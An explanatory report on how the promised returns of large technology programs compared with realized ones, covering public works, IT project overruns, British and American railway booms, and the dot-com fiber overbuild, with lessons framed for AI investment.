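# What large technology programs promised and returned, and what that implies for AI investment

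## Promised and realized returns, and how to compare them

Technologies that need a lot of money up front usually come with a forecast. A railway company publishes the traffic it expects, a government describes the cures a research program will bring, or a consultancy estimates the dollar value of a market that does not yet exist. Investors and legislators commit money partly because of these forecasts, and some years later anyone can check them against the results. The largest such check covers public works such as dams, railways and roads. Finished projects typically delivered between 30 and 77 percent of the promised ratio of benefits to costs, depending on the type of project. Those figures use a narrow definition of "benefits", and they are of little use for judging some of what people mean by a technology's return.

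### Four kinds of return

Investor return is what the people who financed a technology earned on their money. Market size is what customers spend on it, usually in a given year. Labor productivity is output per hour worked, while total factor productivity is the growth in output not explained by more labor or capital. Social return is the gain to everyone, including users and later firms, regardless of who paid for the investment.

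Market size, investor returns and benefits to users can differ widely. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion to build a network and goes bankrupt, and a second company buys the network for $1 billion and rents it out cheaply. The original lenders have lost most of their money, and because prices are so low, the market in dollars may stay far below the forecast. Yet the firms that rent the network may get more done per hour, and their customers may gain too. A monopoly can have the opposite effect, earning high returns for its shareholders while charging users nearly everything the service is worth to them. So a forecast that a market will reach a trillion dollars is not, by itself, a forecast of profits or living standards.

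The Channel Tunnel between Britain and France did badly for its investors. According to Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Un-fittest* (2009), construction cost 80 percent more than planned and financing 140 percent more, while revenue was half the forecast. The internal rate of return (the yearly yield at which a project's costs and receipts balance) was minus 14.5 percent. Passengers got a convenient service at a heavily subsidized price, but a 2006 evaluation concluded that the British economy as a whole would have done better without the tunnel, so the social return was poor too.

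### The outside view

The realized-to-promised ratio puts such outcomes on a common scale by dividing each outcome by its forecast for the same measure and date. A ratio of 1 means the outcome matched the forecast, and 0.5 means it was half the forecast. For costs, a higher ratio is worse, and anything above 1 is an overrun. A market that reaches its predicted size ten years late has a ratio below 1 for the forecast year, even if people later remember the prediction as correct.

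A ratio from a single program is only anecdotal evidence. A set of comparable past cases is called a reference class, and a base rate is how often, or to what degree, something happened in that class. Taking the outside view means forecasting from the base rate, while taking the inside view means forecasting from the details of the case at hand, such as its engineers, schedule, and order book.

The idea goes back to *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), which called the two methods the "external" and "internal" approach. The two psychologists noticed that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take, even after years of missing their own deadlines, and named this the planning fallacy. Part of their explanation is that small risks add up. A building finishes on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes, and the weather holds. If ten independent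 mishaps each have a 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent, but a planner who looks at them one by one sees ten unlikely events. With the external approach, the planner looks at how long such projects usually take instead of listing possible mishaps.

In 1976 Kahneman belonged to a team writing a high school curriculum on decision making in Israel, and its members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar groups had fared. By Kahneman's account in McKinsey Quarterly, the expert answered that about 40 percent had failed and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this but had not used it in his own guess. The team carried on and finished some eight years later. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, attribute this neglect of past statistics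 to people's strong tendency to treat each problem as unique.

Details of the case still count for something. Kahneman and Tversky recommended starting from the average of the reference class and moving toward one's own estimate only as far as such estimates have proved reliable:

corrected forecast = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r measures how well such estimates predict results, from 0 (no predictive value) to 1 (perfect prediction). If past projects delivered half of what their backers promised, the present backers expect to deliver everything they promise, and r is 0.3, the corrected forecast is 0.5 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.65 of the promise.

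Kahneman and Tversky also saw that two development projects in different fields may seem impossible to compare in dollars but compare quite well in percentage overruns, because an overrun reflects how realistic the planning was. This report uses ratios mainly for that reason. It is still difficult to decide which past cases belong in the reference class, and they thought some questions, such as the demand for nuclear energy in 2000, had little relevant history to draw on.

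### The record of public works

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, has collected forecasts and outcomes for more than two decades. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) covers 2,062 public investments of eight types in 104 countries from 1927 to 2013. It compares estimated with actual construction costs, and estimated benefits with actual benefits in the first year of operation or the nearest year with data. The estimates are those in place when the decision to build was made, since later revisions could not have influenced it.

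| Project type | Projects with cost data / benefit data | Actual ÷ estimated cost | Actual ÷ estimated benefits | Benefits ratio ÷ cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 243 / 84 | 1.96 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Bus rapid transit | 6 / 4 | 1.41 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Rail | 264 / 74 | 1.40 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Tunnels | 48 / 23 | 1.36 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Power plants | 100 / 23 | 1.36 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Buildings | 24 / 20 | 1.36 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
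| Bridges | 49 / 26 | 1.32 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Roads | 869 / 532 | 1.24 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

The last column divides the benefits ratio by the cost ratio to give the share of the promised benefit-cost ratio that projects achieved. On average, every type of project cost more and delivered less benefit than forecast. Cost errors were larger than benefit errors for almost every type, and the benefit forecasts for buildings, bridges, roads and power plants were close to right. Forecasts for rail and bus rapid transit (bus lines with their own lanes and stations) were far off on both costs and benefits, although the bus figures come from a very small sample of six projects.

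Flyvbjerg and Bester state the result in terms of the forecast, which typically overstates the benefit-cost ratio by roughly 50 to 200 percent. Their averages imply a wider range, from 29 percent for roads to 236 percent for bus rapid transit. They also give two figures for the overrun on dams, 85 percent in the text and 96 percent in the table.

The successful projects did not make up for the rest, unlike in a venture capital fund, where a few great successes can. In 80 percent of cases, the extra benefits, if any, did not cover the extra cost, and the losses in those cases outweighed the gains in the others. The Great Belt road bridge in Denmark was one of the projects that beat their forecasts. It cost 45 percent more than planned but brought 90 percent more benefit, so its ratio of benefit to cost was about 1.3 times the forecast. Flyvbjerg and Bester suspect that the true record is worse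 than their sample, because owners of badly run projects are less likely to keep or release the figures.

An older and smaller sample shows how the calculation works, and where it is loose. In a lecture at Delft, Flyvbjerg (2007), in *Truth and Lies About Megaprojects*, reported that 58 rail projects had cost 44.7 percent more than estimated, while passenger traffic on 25 rail projects was 51.4 percent below forecast. If benefits follow traffic, the realized share of the promised benefit-cost ratio is

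(1 − 0.514) ÷ (1 + 0.447) = 0.486 ÷ 1.447 ≈ 0.34

or about a third. Roads in the same sample ran 20.4 percent over on cost but carried 9.5 percent more traffic than forecast, which gives 0.91.

Dividing one average by another gives only an approximate ratio, for two reasons. The averages come from different sets of projects, one of 58 and the other of 25. Even when the projects are the same, the ratio of two averages generally differs from the average of the ratios. If one railway meets its budget and gets 80 percent of its forecast traffic, and another costs double and gets 20 percent, their individual ratios are 0.8 and 0.1, which average 0.45, but dividing average traffic by average cost gives 0.33. Flyvbjerg had both figures for twelve urban rail projects, an average cost overrun of 40.3 percent and an average traffic shortfall of 47.8 percent, which give a ratio of 0.37. Using the same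 projects for both averages avoids the first problem but not the second. The same caution applies to the table above, because only 327 of the 2,062 projects had data on both costs and benefits. Rail's ratio is also higher in the larger sample, at 0.47, so "about a third" and "just under half" are both defensible base rates for the same kind of project.

### Forecast error and value

Timo Välilä, an economist at the European Investment Bank, questioned in a 2024 reply how much these ratios show about whether the projects were worth building. Välilä accepts that the forecast errors are large and systematic, but disputes Flyvbjerg and Bester's inference that many of the projects probably wasted resources and that cost-benefit analysis is "broken".

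In this database, "benefits" means demand in the first year, which for transport projects is counted in vehicles or passengers. Converting demand into benefits requires knowing what a trip is worth. The benefit in a year is B = w × Q, where Q is the number of trips and w is the unknown value of each. In the ratio of actual to forecast benefits, w cancels, so we can calculate the forecast error without it. But whether benefits exceed costs depends on w, which we can't determine from data on forecast errors.

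The calculation needs strong assumptions even to measure error in the benefit-cost ratio. Demand has to stay at its first-year level for the life of the project, or grow just fast enough to offset discounting. User benefits have to rise in proportion to demand. Market prices have to reflect true social costs, with no side effects such as pollution. The database omits both operating and maintenance costs and wider benefits, so those costs have to be zero or equal to the wider benefits.

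Välilä then used simulated projects with a 25-year life to test whether errors of this size are compatible with worthwhile projects. The answer depends on how large the expected yearly benefit is relative to construction cost. If costs are 1.43 times the estimate and demand is 0.83 times the estimate, the averages across the eight types, the realized benefit-cost ratio is 58 percent of the promised one. With future benefits discounted at 4 percent a year, a project expected to produce yearly benefits worth 20 percent of its construction cost has a realized ratio of about 1.8 instead of the promised 3.1, so it was still well worth building. A project expected to produce 10 percent has a realized ratio of 0.9 instead of about 1.6, which is a small loss.

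In 1,000 random draws, with the expected yearly benefit between 10 and 50 percent of construction cost and the discount rate between 4 and 10 percent, the average project's benefits exceeded its costs 87.5 percent of the time. For bus rapid transit, the worst type, the share was 51 percent. Välilä chose the ranges for illustration, so these shares are not estimates of how many real projects paid off. Välilä also concedes that yearly benefits from long-lived infrastructure may well fall below the 10 percent floor, where losses become likely. The simulation does show that a project can fall far short of expectations and still be worthwhile. The data on actual projects show only that they were more expensive and less used than expected. They don't show that cost-benefit analysis is a flawed method, since planners forecast costs and demand for every project whether or not anyone does such an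 analysis.

Flyvbjerg and Bester had anticipated part of this. Where they have data for later years, projects that start below forecast tend to stay below it. More than five years after opening, the Channel Tunnel carried 45 percent of the train passengers predicted for its first year, and it still had not caught up after twenty years. They also argue that wider benefits, such as higher property values, should rise and fall with traffic. Both points strengthen the case for using first-year demand to measure forecast error, but Välilä seems to be right that the value of a trip is still missing.

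An investor who pays a price based on the full promise can lose money when the project delivers only 58 percent of it, even if the public is glad to have the railway.

### Software costs and the fat tail

Averages are even less informative for information technology. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found an average cost overrun of 27 percent among 1,471 IT projects, but one project in six had an overrun that averaged 200 percent. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects finished between 2002 and 2014. The median project came in on budget, but the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8. The most extreme case, a small workflow program, had a budget of $1,500 and cost about $425,000, some 280 times as much.

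Among projects in this sample that cost more than twice their budget, overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values thin out slowly. These 495 projects make up about 11 percent of the sample, though the paper prints 26.5 percent. With the fitted exponent of 2.3, the chance that a project already past twice its budget goes past x times its budget is (x ÷ 2) to the power −1.3. That is about 41 percent for four times the budget and 5 percent for twenty times. Under a bell curve, which many managers assume, the chance of going past twenty times would be practically zero.

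Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect the cause is that software components depend on one another, so trouble in one spreads to the rest. Their simulation of a 300-part system produces a similar tail, but they designed it with two parts that have exceptionally many connections. The result therefore shows only that this mechanism could be the cause.

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 types of project and found the fattest tail in IT, the only type whose fitted distribution has an infinite mean. With an infinite mean, the average overrun never settles down as more projects are added, because eventually one is large enough to move it. A planner can roughly cover the risk on a power plant by adding the average overrun to the budget, but a software project may have no stable average to add, so the useful base rate is the chance of a disastrous overrun.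 The first two studies also found schedule overruns, but none of these figures measures what the software was worth.

### Why forecasts err in one direction

Flyvbjerg rejects the usual technical explanations for forecasting errors, such as poor data and crude models. Honest errors of that kind should scatter around zero and shrink as methods improve, but cost overruns in the transport sample were as large at the end of a 70-year period as at the start.

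Flyvbjerg considers two other causes. One is optimism, or the planning fallacy, in which forecasters believe their own estimates. It fits the direction of the errors, but the experiments behind it mostly involve simple tasks outside professional life, and professional railway forecasters would presumably learn from earlier projects. The other is deliberate misrepresentation. Projects compete for limited funds, and a low cost estimate helps to win them. Flyvbjerg quotes interviews with British officials, planners and consultants that support this explanation. One planner said that planners often know the real costs but find it hard to tell politicians, because "high costs reduce the chances of national funding." In the lecture, Flyvbjerg said that optimism explains more where political pressure is low, and misrepresentation more where it is high. That is plausible, though interviews from one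 country cannot show how common misrepresentation is elsewhere.

Forecasts of returns can also prove too high without self-deception or lying. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, show that choosing among projects is enough to produce the bias. For example, ten projects might each return 1.5 times their cost if built. The forecasters are unbiased but imprecise. They forecast 1.0 for five projects and 2.0 for the other five, so the average forecast is right. A ministry builds the five with forecasts of 2.0. Each returns 1.5, or 75 percent of its forecast, and an auditor who sees only finished projects finds every forecast too high. Economists call this the winner's curse.

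The argument weakens Flyvbjerg's case against honest error, because such errors no longer average out to zero among projects selected for their high forecasts. It also explains the lack of improvement over time, as long as forecasts remain imprecise and ministries keep choosing the projects with the best ones. Flyvbjerg and Bester concede that their data may contain this kind of selection and that it is hard to correct for, since unbuilt projects have no outcomes to compare. Eliasson and Fosgerau's examples, drawn from a database of projects, suggest that the effect can be substantial. In the same examples, benefit-cost ratios remained useful for choosing between projects even when the forecasts were very uncertain. In the imaginary ministry's case, the promised ratio of 2.0 was wrong, but all five projects were still worth building.

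## Railways in Britain and the United States

Private investors paid for nearly all of Britain's early railways, so promoters had to persuade shareholders that a line would make money. They also needed an act of Parliament to compel landowners to sell. Parliamentary committees heard evidence on each line's expected cost and traffic, which left a record of what promoters promised. During the Railway Mania, a surge of railway promotion in the mid-1840s, that evidence typically pointed to a profit of about 7 percent a year on capital, and many shareholders hoped for 10. The new lines in service by 1850 earned 4.5 percent at best. In the United States, railroads stopped paying interest on a third of their bonds within two years of the Panic of 1873. Yet estimates of how much railroads added to the American economy in 1890 range from about 3 percent to 27 percent.

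### How promoters estimated traffic

The standard method of estimating railway traffic dates from the hearings on the London and Birmingham Railway in 1832. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, describes how "traffic takers" watched the roads day and night for two weeks. They allowed ten passengers for a four-horse coach and eight for a two-horse coach, then doubled the total because a railway would attract new travelers. For freight, they counted only goods already moving by road in the direction of the line. They expected traffic to reach its new level within about a year of the line's opening and stay there.

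The method was open to abuse. In 1868 Edward Watkin, a railway manager, amused a meeting of shareholders with the story of a traffic taker who counted the sheep at a country fair, assumed that as many would travel every day of the year, and then doubled or trebled the number for "development". In Watkin's story, the line would pay 15 percent from sheep alone. Odlyzko quotes the passage in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*.

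The earlier boom of the mid-1830s, when most promoters promised returns of 10 to 15 percent, is a fairer test. M. C. Reed, a historian whose figures Odlyzko reproduces, compared the 1836 estimates for six lines with their results in 1843. Those lines accounted for about a sixth of the capital in British railways.

| Six British railways | 1836 estimate | 1843 result | Result ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
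| Construction cost | £5.69 million | £11.60 million | 2.04 |
| Yearly revenue | £1.05 million | £0.84 million | 0.80 |
| Yearly working expenses | £0.46 million | £0.32 million | 0.70 |
| Yearly profit, before interest | £0.59 million | £0.52 million | 0.89 |
| Profit as a share of cost | 10.3% | 4.5% | 0.44 |

Total profit was only about a tenth below the forecast, but the lines cost twice as much as planned, so the rate of return was less than half the rate promised. Dividing the ratio of actual to forecast revenue by the same ratio for cost gives 0.39. Flyvbjerg's samples of modern rail projects give about a third and just under a half.

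By 1845 traffic had grown, and revenue was probably within 5 or 10 percent of the 1836 estimates. Odlyzko attributes this accuracy to luck, because several errors canceled out. More passengers came than the traffic takers expected, but they made shorter trips. Railway managers preferred to quote the passenger numbers, and soon nearly everyone believed that traffic had beaten all expectations. Dividends averaged 5 to 6 percent, and several lines paid 10 percent. *This time is different* (Odlyzko 2010) uses the 1830s boom as an example of a wildly speculative episode that was profitable for investors. The lines had looked disappointing in 1843, but two years later their results were an argument for building many more.

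### The Railway Mania

Parliament authorized 91 miles of railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Britain had only about 2,500 miles in service at the end of 1845. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, close to the national government's entire budget of about £50 million. By then enthusiasm had faded, and in 1850 Parliament authorized just 8 miles. By the end of 1850, companies had opened about half of the mileage authorized from 1844 to 1846, and they abandoned much of the rest.

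Promoters of the lines authorized in 1845 told Parliament to expect yearly profits of £2.85 million on £40.9 million of capital, or 7 percent. Investors mostly treated such figures as a safe minimum. In August 1846 the chairman of the London and North Western Railway warned shareholders that the company probably could not maintain its existing dividend, and the shares fell about 5 percent in two days.

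No one has matched forecasts to results line by line for the Mania, because mergers soon muddled the accounts, so Odlyzko works from industry totals. At the promised £20,000 a mile, the roughly 4,000 new miles should have cost about £80 million, and by the promoters' ratios they should have brought in £9.1 million a year. They brought in at most £6 million in 1850. After working expenses of 40 percent, that leaves £3.6 million, which is a 4.5 percent return on the £80 million and a realized-to-promised ratio of 0.64. The true ratio must be lower, because this calculation assumes the lines were built on budget, and railway insiders knew the estimates left out predictable expenses.

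The later lines earned the least. A shareholders' committee that examined the accounts of the York and North Midland Railway found that lines authorized before 1845 were earning 7.65 percent after interest, those authorized in 1845 were earning 4.15 percent, and those authorized in 1846 were earning only 0.07 percent. Charlotte Brontë's shares in the company rose from an original price of £50 to £120, but at the end of 1849 she wrote that they were down to £20. Charles Darwin's shares in the London and North Western had lost about 55 percent from their peak. According to the website *Railway Mania*, share prices across the industry had doubled between 1843 and the autumn of 1845 before their long fall.

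Investors could have noticed that the individual forecasts did not add up. Odlyzko infers from the size of the planned network and the returns investors hoped for that they were counting on industry revenue of about £60 million by 1850 or 1852. That would have been more than 10 percent of GDP and as much as the country paid in taxes. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million, a quarter of that, though it reached £109 million by 1905. The network eventually peaked at about 24,000 miles. Enthusiasts had expected 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, so they were roughly right about its size but some seventy years too early. For an investor who wants 5 percent a year, a profit that arrives even fifty years late has lost more than nine-tenths of its value.

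Historians disagree about why people paid so much. Odlyzko blames a "collective hallucination" in which investors ignored published evidence. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) studied investor records and found very few naive buyers. Railway insiders invested large sums of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors, so it is hard to call the Mania a simple swindle.

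Another explanation for the fall in share prices is that the risk of railways became harder to offset. Investors could offset it by holding other assets while railways were a small experiment, but not once the whole economy depended on them. Share prices would then fall even if nobody had made a mistake. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, tested this explanation with a daily share index for 1843 to 1850 and found little evidence for it.

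In a separate study, Campbell found that differences in dividends, growth and risk explained differences in share prices in every week of the sample, for both railways and other companies, and concluded that the prices were not the result of a bubble. But comparing companies can miss an error that all investors share, such as expecting a few good years to continue. If a bubble is a rise in prices beyond what later earnings could justify, followed by a collapse, the Mania looks like one, even if most investors were experienced and priced the shares consistently.

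### The American boom and the Panic of 1873

American railroads relied more on debt. *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (Ahamed, 2026) reports that the network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, and that bonds paid for more than three-quarters of the construction. Spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, nearly 5 percent of GDP, and averaged about 2.5 percent over the 1870s and 1880s, similar to the share Ahamed expects for AI. Companies duplicated one another's routes and built through thinly populated states that could not supply enough traffic. By the fall of 1872, barely 100 of 350 railroad companies were paying dividends.

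Jay Cooke, America's most prominent banker, had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to Puget Sound. War between France and Prussia had unsettled the European markets that usually bought American railroad bonds, and by the start of 1873 Cooke had raised only $14 million. He began lending the railroad his bank's money, which depositors could withdraw at any time. On September 18, 1873, the big New York banks refused him further credit and his bank closed. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days. Within two years, one in three American railroad bonds was in default, and companies had stopped building new lines.

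A bond commits a company to paying a specified amount of interest, so the defaults give at least a rough measure of how often companies broke their promises. They don't measure how much bondholders ultimately lost, since a railroad that stops paying interest still has track and land. Ahamed estimates that the panic set the network back by about half a decade. Two more construction booms followed, in 1881 and 1893, and both ended in busts.

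### Fogel's social saving

In the mid-twentieth century, many historians thought that American growth would have been impossible without railroads. The economic historian Robert Fogel pointed out that the growth of railroads and of the economy at the same time did not prove this. If canals could do the same job at nearly the same cost, losing the railroads would have made little difference. Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, proposed to measure that difference as a "social saving":

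social saving = cost of moving the goods without railroads − actual cost of moving them

The social saving of railways is the extra cost of shipping the same goods between the same places in the same year without them. Fogel argued that this overstates the loss from having no railways, because people would have adapted. Suppose it costs $100 to send a load of wheat east by rail and $150 by water. The social saving is $50, but a farmer who could sell the wheat locally for $30 less than he would earn after paying for rail would lose only $30.

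Lance Davis, an economic historian, set out the steps of the calculation in a review of Fogel's 1964 book. For long-distance trade in 1890, Fogel estimated how much wheat, corn, beef and pork the main Midwestern markets had to sell and how much nearly 200 trading areas in the East and South had to buy. He sampled 30 of the 825 possible routes between them and compared the cost by rail with the cost by water. Water rates alone understated the cost of shipping by water, so he added the cost of lost cargo, reloading, extra wagon trips, slow journeys, frozen canals in winter, and canal construction that the rates did not cover. The saving from using railways came to 0.6 percent of gross national product (GNP).

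Shorter trips from farms to local markets mattered more. Without railroads, farmers far from a waterway would have had to abandon their land. From the value of that land, plus indirect costs, Fogel estimated another 2.1 percent of GNP, for a total of 2.7 percent. New canals and better roads would have cut the 2.1 percent to about 1 percent. The book's best-known conclusion is that without railroads the country would have reached its income of January 1, 1890 by March 31 of the same year.

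### Why later estimates are larger

In a 2016 study, Donaldson and Hornbeck used land prices to measure the gain from railways. Farmland is worth more if crops can reach buyers cheaply, so they estimated how much land values would have fallen if each county had lost its rail connections to other markets. The resulting loss, 3.2 percent of GNP, was close to Fogel's estimate.

Both methods assume that the rest of the economy was efficient, so that an extra dollar spent on labor or materials produced a dollar's worth of goods. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, dropped that assumption. They found in manufacturing census data that costs averaged about 80 percent of revenue. Either high markups or difficulty borrowing could explain why firms did not expand enough to close the gap. If cheaper freight leads a mill to produce another $100 of goods with $80 of inputs, the economy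 gains $20 on top of any saving in freight.

How much of that $20 is a net gain depends on where the workers and materials come from. If they come from another county with a similar gap, most of the gain disappears. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that, with the American population of 1890 held fixed, the economy would have lost 5.5 percent without railroads. They add Fogel's 2.7 percent for transport costs, which brings the loss to 8.2 percent, three times Fogel's figure. If workers could have stayed abroad or left, so that wages kept their purchasing power, the estimated loss is 27 percent.

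| Estimate for 1890 | What it counts | Loss without railroads |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel | Extra transport costs and abandoned farmland | 2.7% |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Lower land values | 3.2% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, fixed population | Lost surplus in production, plus Fogel's figure | 8.2% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, population free to move | Lost surplus in production only | 27% |

The 27 percent comes from a scenario in which the United States has about two-thirds fewer people and a much smaller economy, but workers are assumed to be no worse off. The 8.2 percent figure is the better measure of how much railroads enriched a given population.

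The larger estimates come from counting gains in other industries, not from finding that trains were cheaper to run than Fogel thought. In Hornbeck and Rotemberg's own model, the loss through land values is 3.5 percent of GNP, much the same as in earlier estimates. The increase therefore depends on how well the census measured the other industries' costs. If manufacturers had expenses that the census missed, the gap between revenue and cost was smaller, and so was the gain. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out any effect of railroads on invention, management, or workers' ability to move.

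### Investor losses and public gains

Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate a social return of 48 percent a year on the $8 billion invested in American railroads by 1890. The railroads kept only 7 percent of that return, or about 3.4 percent a year on their capital. The 48 percent must come from the scenario with a much smaller population, because it amounts to $3.8 billion a year, almost a third of GDP. GDP was about $12 billion, judging by figures that the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago published for an earlier version of the study. Using the 8.2 percent loss instead and adding the railroads' own income gives a social return of roughly 16 percent a year, still more than four times what the railroads earned.

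A railroad could charge a mill for carrying its goods, but much of the gain from the extra production went to other people. Lines also outlasted the companies that built them, because track can stay in use for decades, unlike computer chips. In 1855 *The Economist* wrote that Britain's railways were an honor to the country mechanically, but that "commercially, they are great failures." British investors still financed another boom in the 1860s. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) reports that this boom added about as much mileage as the Mania had.

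Railways did what their supporters said they would, but many of the people who paid for them earned little. The estimates for 1890 compare the whole American network with no network at all, so we can't use them to judge whether a second line between the same two towns was worth building. They also don't show that the public needed investors to overbuild in order to benefit. And we can't use railways to estimate how often a costly new technology succeeds, because we already know that they did.

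Returns to investors also become visible sooner than returns to the public. By 1875, anyone could count the railroad bonds in default. The public gain had no agreed measure, and in 2024 economists were still revising their estimates of how large it was in 1890.

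## The dot-com era: network traffic, online trade and productivity

In April 1998, *The Emerging Digital Economy* (Margherio, Henry and colleagues, U.S. Department of Commerce) reported that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It was actually doubling about once a year. Telecom companies built networks for the faster rate, and their American shareholders lost more than $1 trillion when the boom ended. Forecasts of online shopping for 2004 were more than twice actual sales. However, a careful 2002 projection of American productivity was about right for the decade it covered.

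### The 100-day claim

Anything that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of 2^(365/100), or about 12.5, in a year. Over two years it grows by a factor of nearly 160, compared with 4 for something that doubles every year.

| Years of growth | Doubling every 100 days | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 158 times | 4 times |
| 3 | about 2,000 times | 8 times |
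| 4 | about 25,000 times | 16 times |

Andrew Odlyzko, who later wrote the studies of the Railway Mania, worked at AT&T Labs at the time. Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, already pointed out contradictions in the industry's statements about itself. WorldCom's subsidiary UUNET was one of the largest operators of internet backbones, the network's long-distance links. John Sidgmore, who ran WorldCom's internet business, said in a single interview that the company's internet revenue was doubling each year and that the bandwidth of UUNET's links was growing tenfold, although UUNET had not been cutting its prices.

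Odlyzko's *Internet growth myths* estimates that American backbones carried 2,500 to 4,000 terabytes in December 1997 and 20,000 to 35,000 in December 2000, roughly eight times as much. At the Commerce Department's growth rate, traffic in December 2000 would have been at least 4.9 million terabytes. Treated as a three-year forecast, the department's claim has a realized-to-promised ratio of about 0.004.

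Odlyzko's numbers are rough. The government paid for the backbone until the end of 1994 and published good statistics, but most private operators kept their traffic secret, so later figures rest on partial evidence. By "doubling" he meant growth of anywhere from 70 to 150 percent a year, which over three years multiplies traffic by 5 to 16, far below 2,000.

Anyone could have checked the claim without private data. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, started from the 15 terabytes a month that the backbone carried at the end of 1994 and doubled it every three months for six years. At that rate, traffic would have grown almost 17 million times. Divided among 500 million users, a generous count for 2000, the resulting traffic would have been about 1.5 million bits per second per person, around the clock. Most users then had modems that could send at best 28,000 bits per second and used them for less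 than an hour a day.

The claim was true in 1995 and 1996, when the public discovered the web and traffic grew about a hundredfold in two years. By 1997 traffic was only doubling each year, but people kept repeating the old rate. Odlyzko traced the Commerce Department's figure to a white paper from Inktomi, a software company, which attributed it to UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. The Commerce report credits UUNET in one chapter but states the claim as fact in its introduction. The Associated Press then reported it as something "the government said."

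Odlyzko explained in 2010 that O'Dell and Sidgmore had mostly been talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network, not traffic on the whole internet. The number was too high even for capacity. In a talk in May 2000, O'Dell claimed tenfold growth a year, but his slides showed UUNET's domestic network growing about sevenfold.

Many engineers knew the claim about traffic growth was false. Odlyzko asked members of the North American Network Operators' Group, an association of people who run internet networks, what they had believed during the boom. In his summary of their replies, those who had joined small companies late in the 1990s had often taken the claim seriously because their own traffic sometimes grew that fast. Veterans at large networks had been sure it was false but had not said so in public. Some did not want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders. The claim was also useful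 to them, since nobody examined an expansion plan too closely when the internet was thought to be growing so fast.

AT&T's internet unit was telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year, while researchers elsewhere in the company were publishing estimates that it only doubled. At a meeting at the end of 2000, Odlyzko persuaded the unit's managers and engineers that the lower figure was right. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold a year, so the lower figure meant that its market share was doubling instead of shrinking. Many of them still seemed disappointed, because a falling share had been a good argument for getting more money from head office.

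### From the claim to unused fiber

A false estimate of traffic growth does harm only if companies build networks to match it. Late in 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, so the supply of American fiber could not meet demand within the next few years. Jack Grubman, a Wall Street telecom analyst, called the shares of companies with bandwidth to sell "good values at any price."

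Odlyzko estimates that telecom companies increased the miles of US long-distance fiber about fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Over the same years, engineers learned to send many more colors of light through each strand, which multiplied its potential capacity by about 100. Together these changes raised potential capacity about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

The fourfold figure follows from what the networks carried at the start. At the end of 1997 the internet took up only 10 percent of long-distance bandwidth and was doubling yearly. Private data lines took up 45 percent and were growing 40 percent a year. Phone calls accounted for the other 45 percent and were growing 10 percent a year. Four years later, demand as a multiple of the 1997 level would be

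0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.6 + 1.7 + 0.7 = 4.0

If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days instead, the first term alone would have been about 2,500. Even a 500-fold increase in capacity would then have left a severe shortage, so building that capacity was reasonable for anyone who believed the claim. By Odlyzko's account, the industry also mistakenly applied the internet's supposed growth rate to the whole network, when the internet was still a small part of it.

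By 2002 the average traffic on all American backbones combined was about 300 billion bits per second, while a single fiber with the best equipment of the day could carry 800 billion. *Fundamental instability* (Noam, 2006) reports that some carriers had left more than 90 percent of their fiber "dark", with no equipment sending light through it. In Washington, D.C., companies dug up the same streets so often to lay cable alongside one another's that the mayor suspended the digging, according to Charles Gerena of the Richmond Fed.

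Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* cites an estimate that traffic filled 5 to 15 percent of the backbone capacity that was equipped and ready for use. Some of the rest was idle for good reasons. Carriers kept spare fibers running in case a line broke, and they could buy capacity only in steps, each four times as large as the last. Customers also paid for fast links they rarely filled because they wanted quick responses.

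The price of a circuit fell by 50 to 70 percent every year from 1998 to 2003. Even at 50 percent a year, a circuit that rented for $1,000 in 1998 would have rented for about $31 in 2003. A network costs a great deal to build and very little to run, so a company with empty fiber will accept almost any price, and its competitors have to match it. Noam estimates that the American telecom industry lost more than $1 trillion of market value and 180,000 jobs in the crash, along with a continuous stream of bankruptcies. Worldwide, telecom shares lost $4 trillion, and the industry had built up more than $1 trillion of debt.

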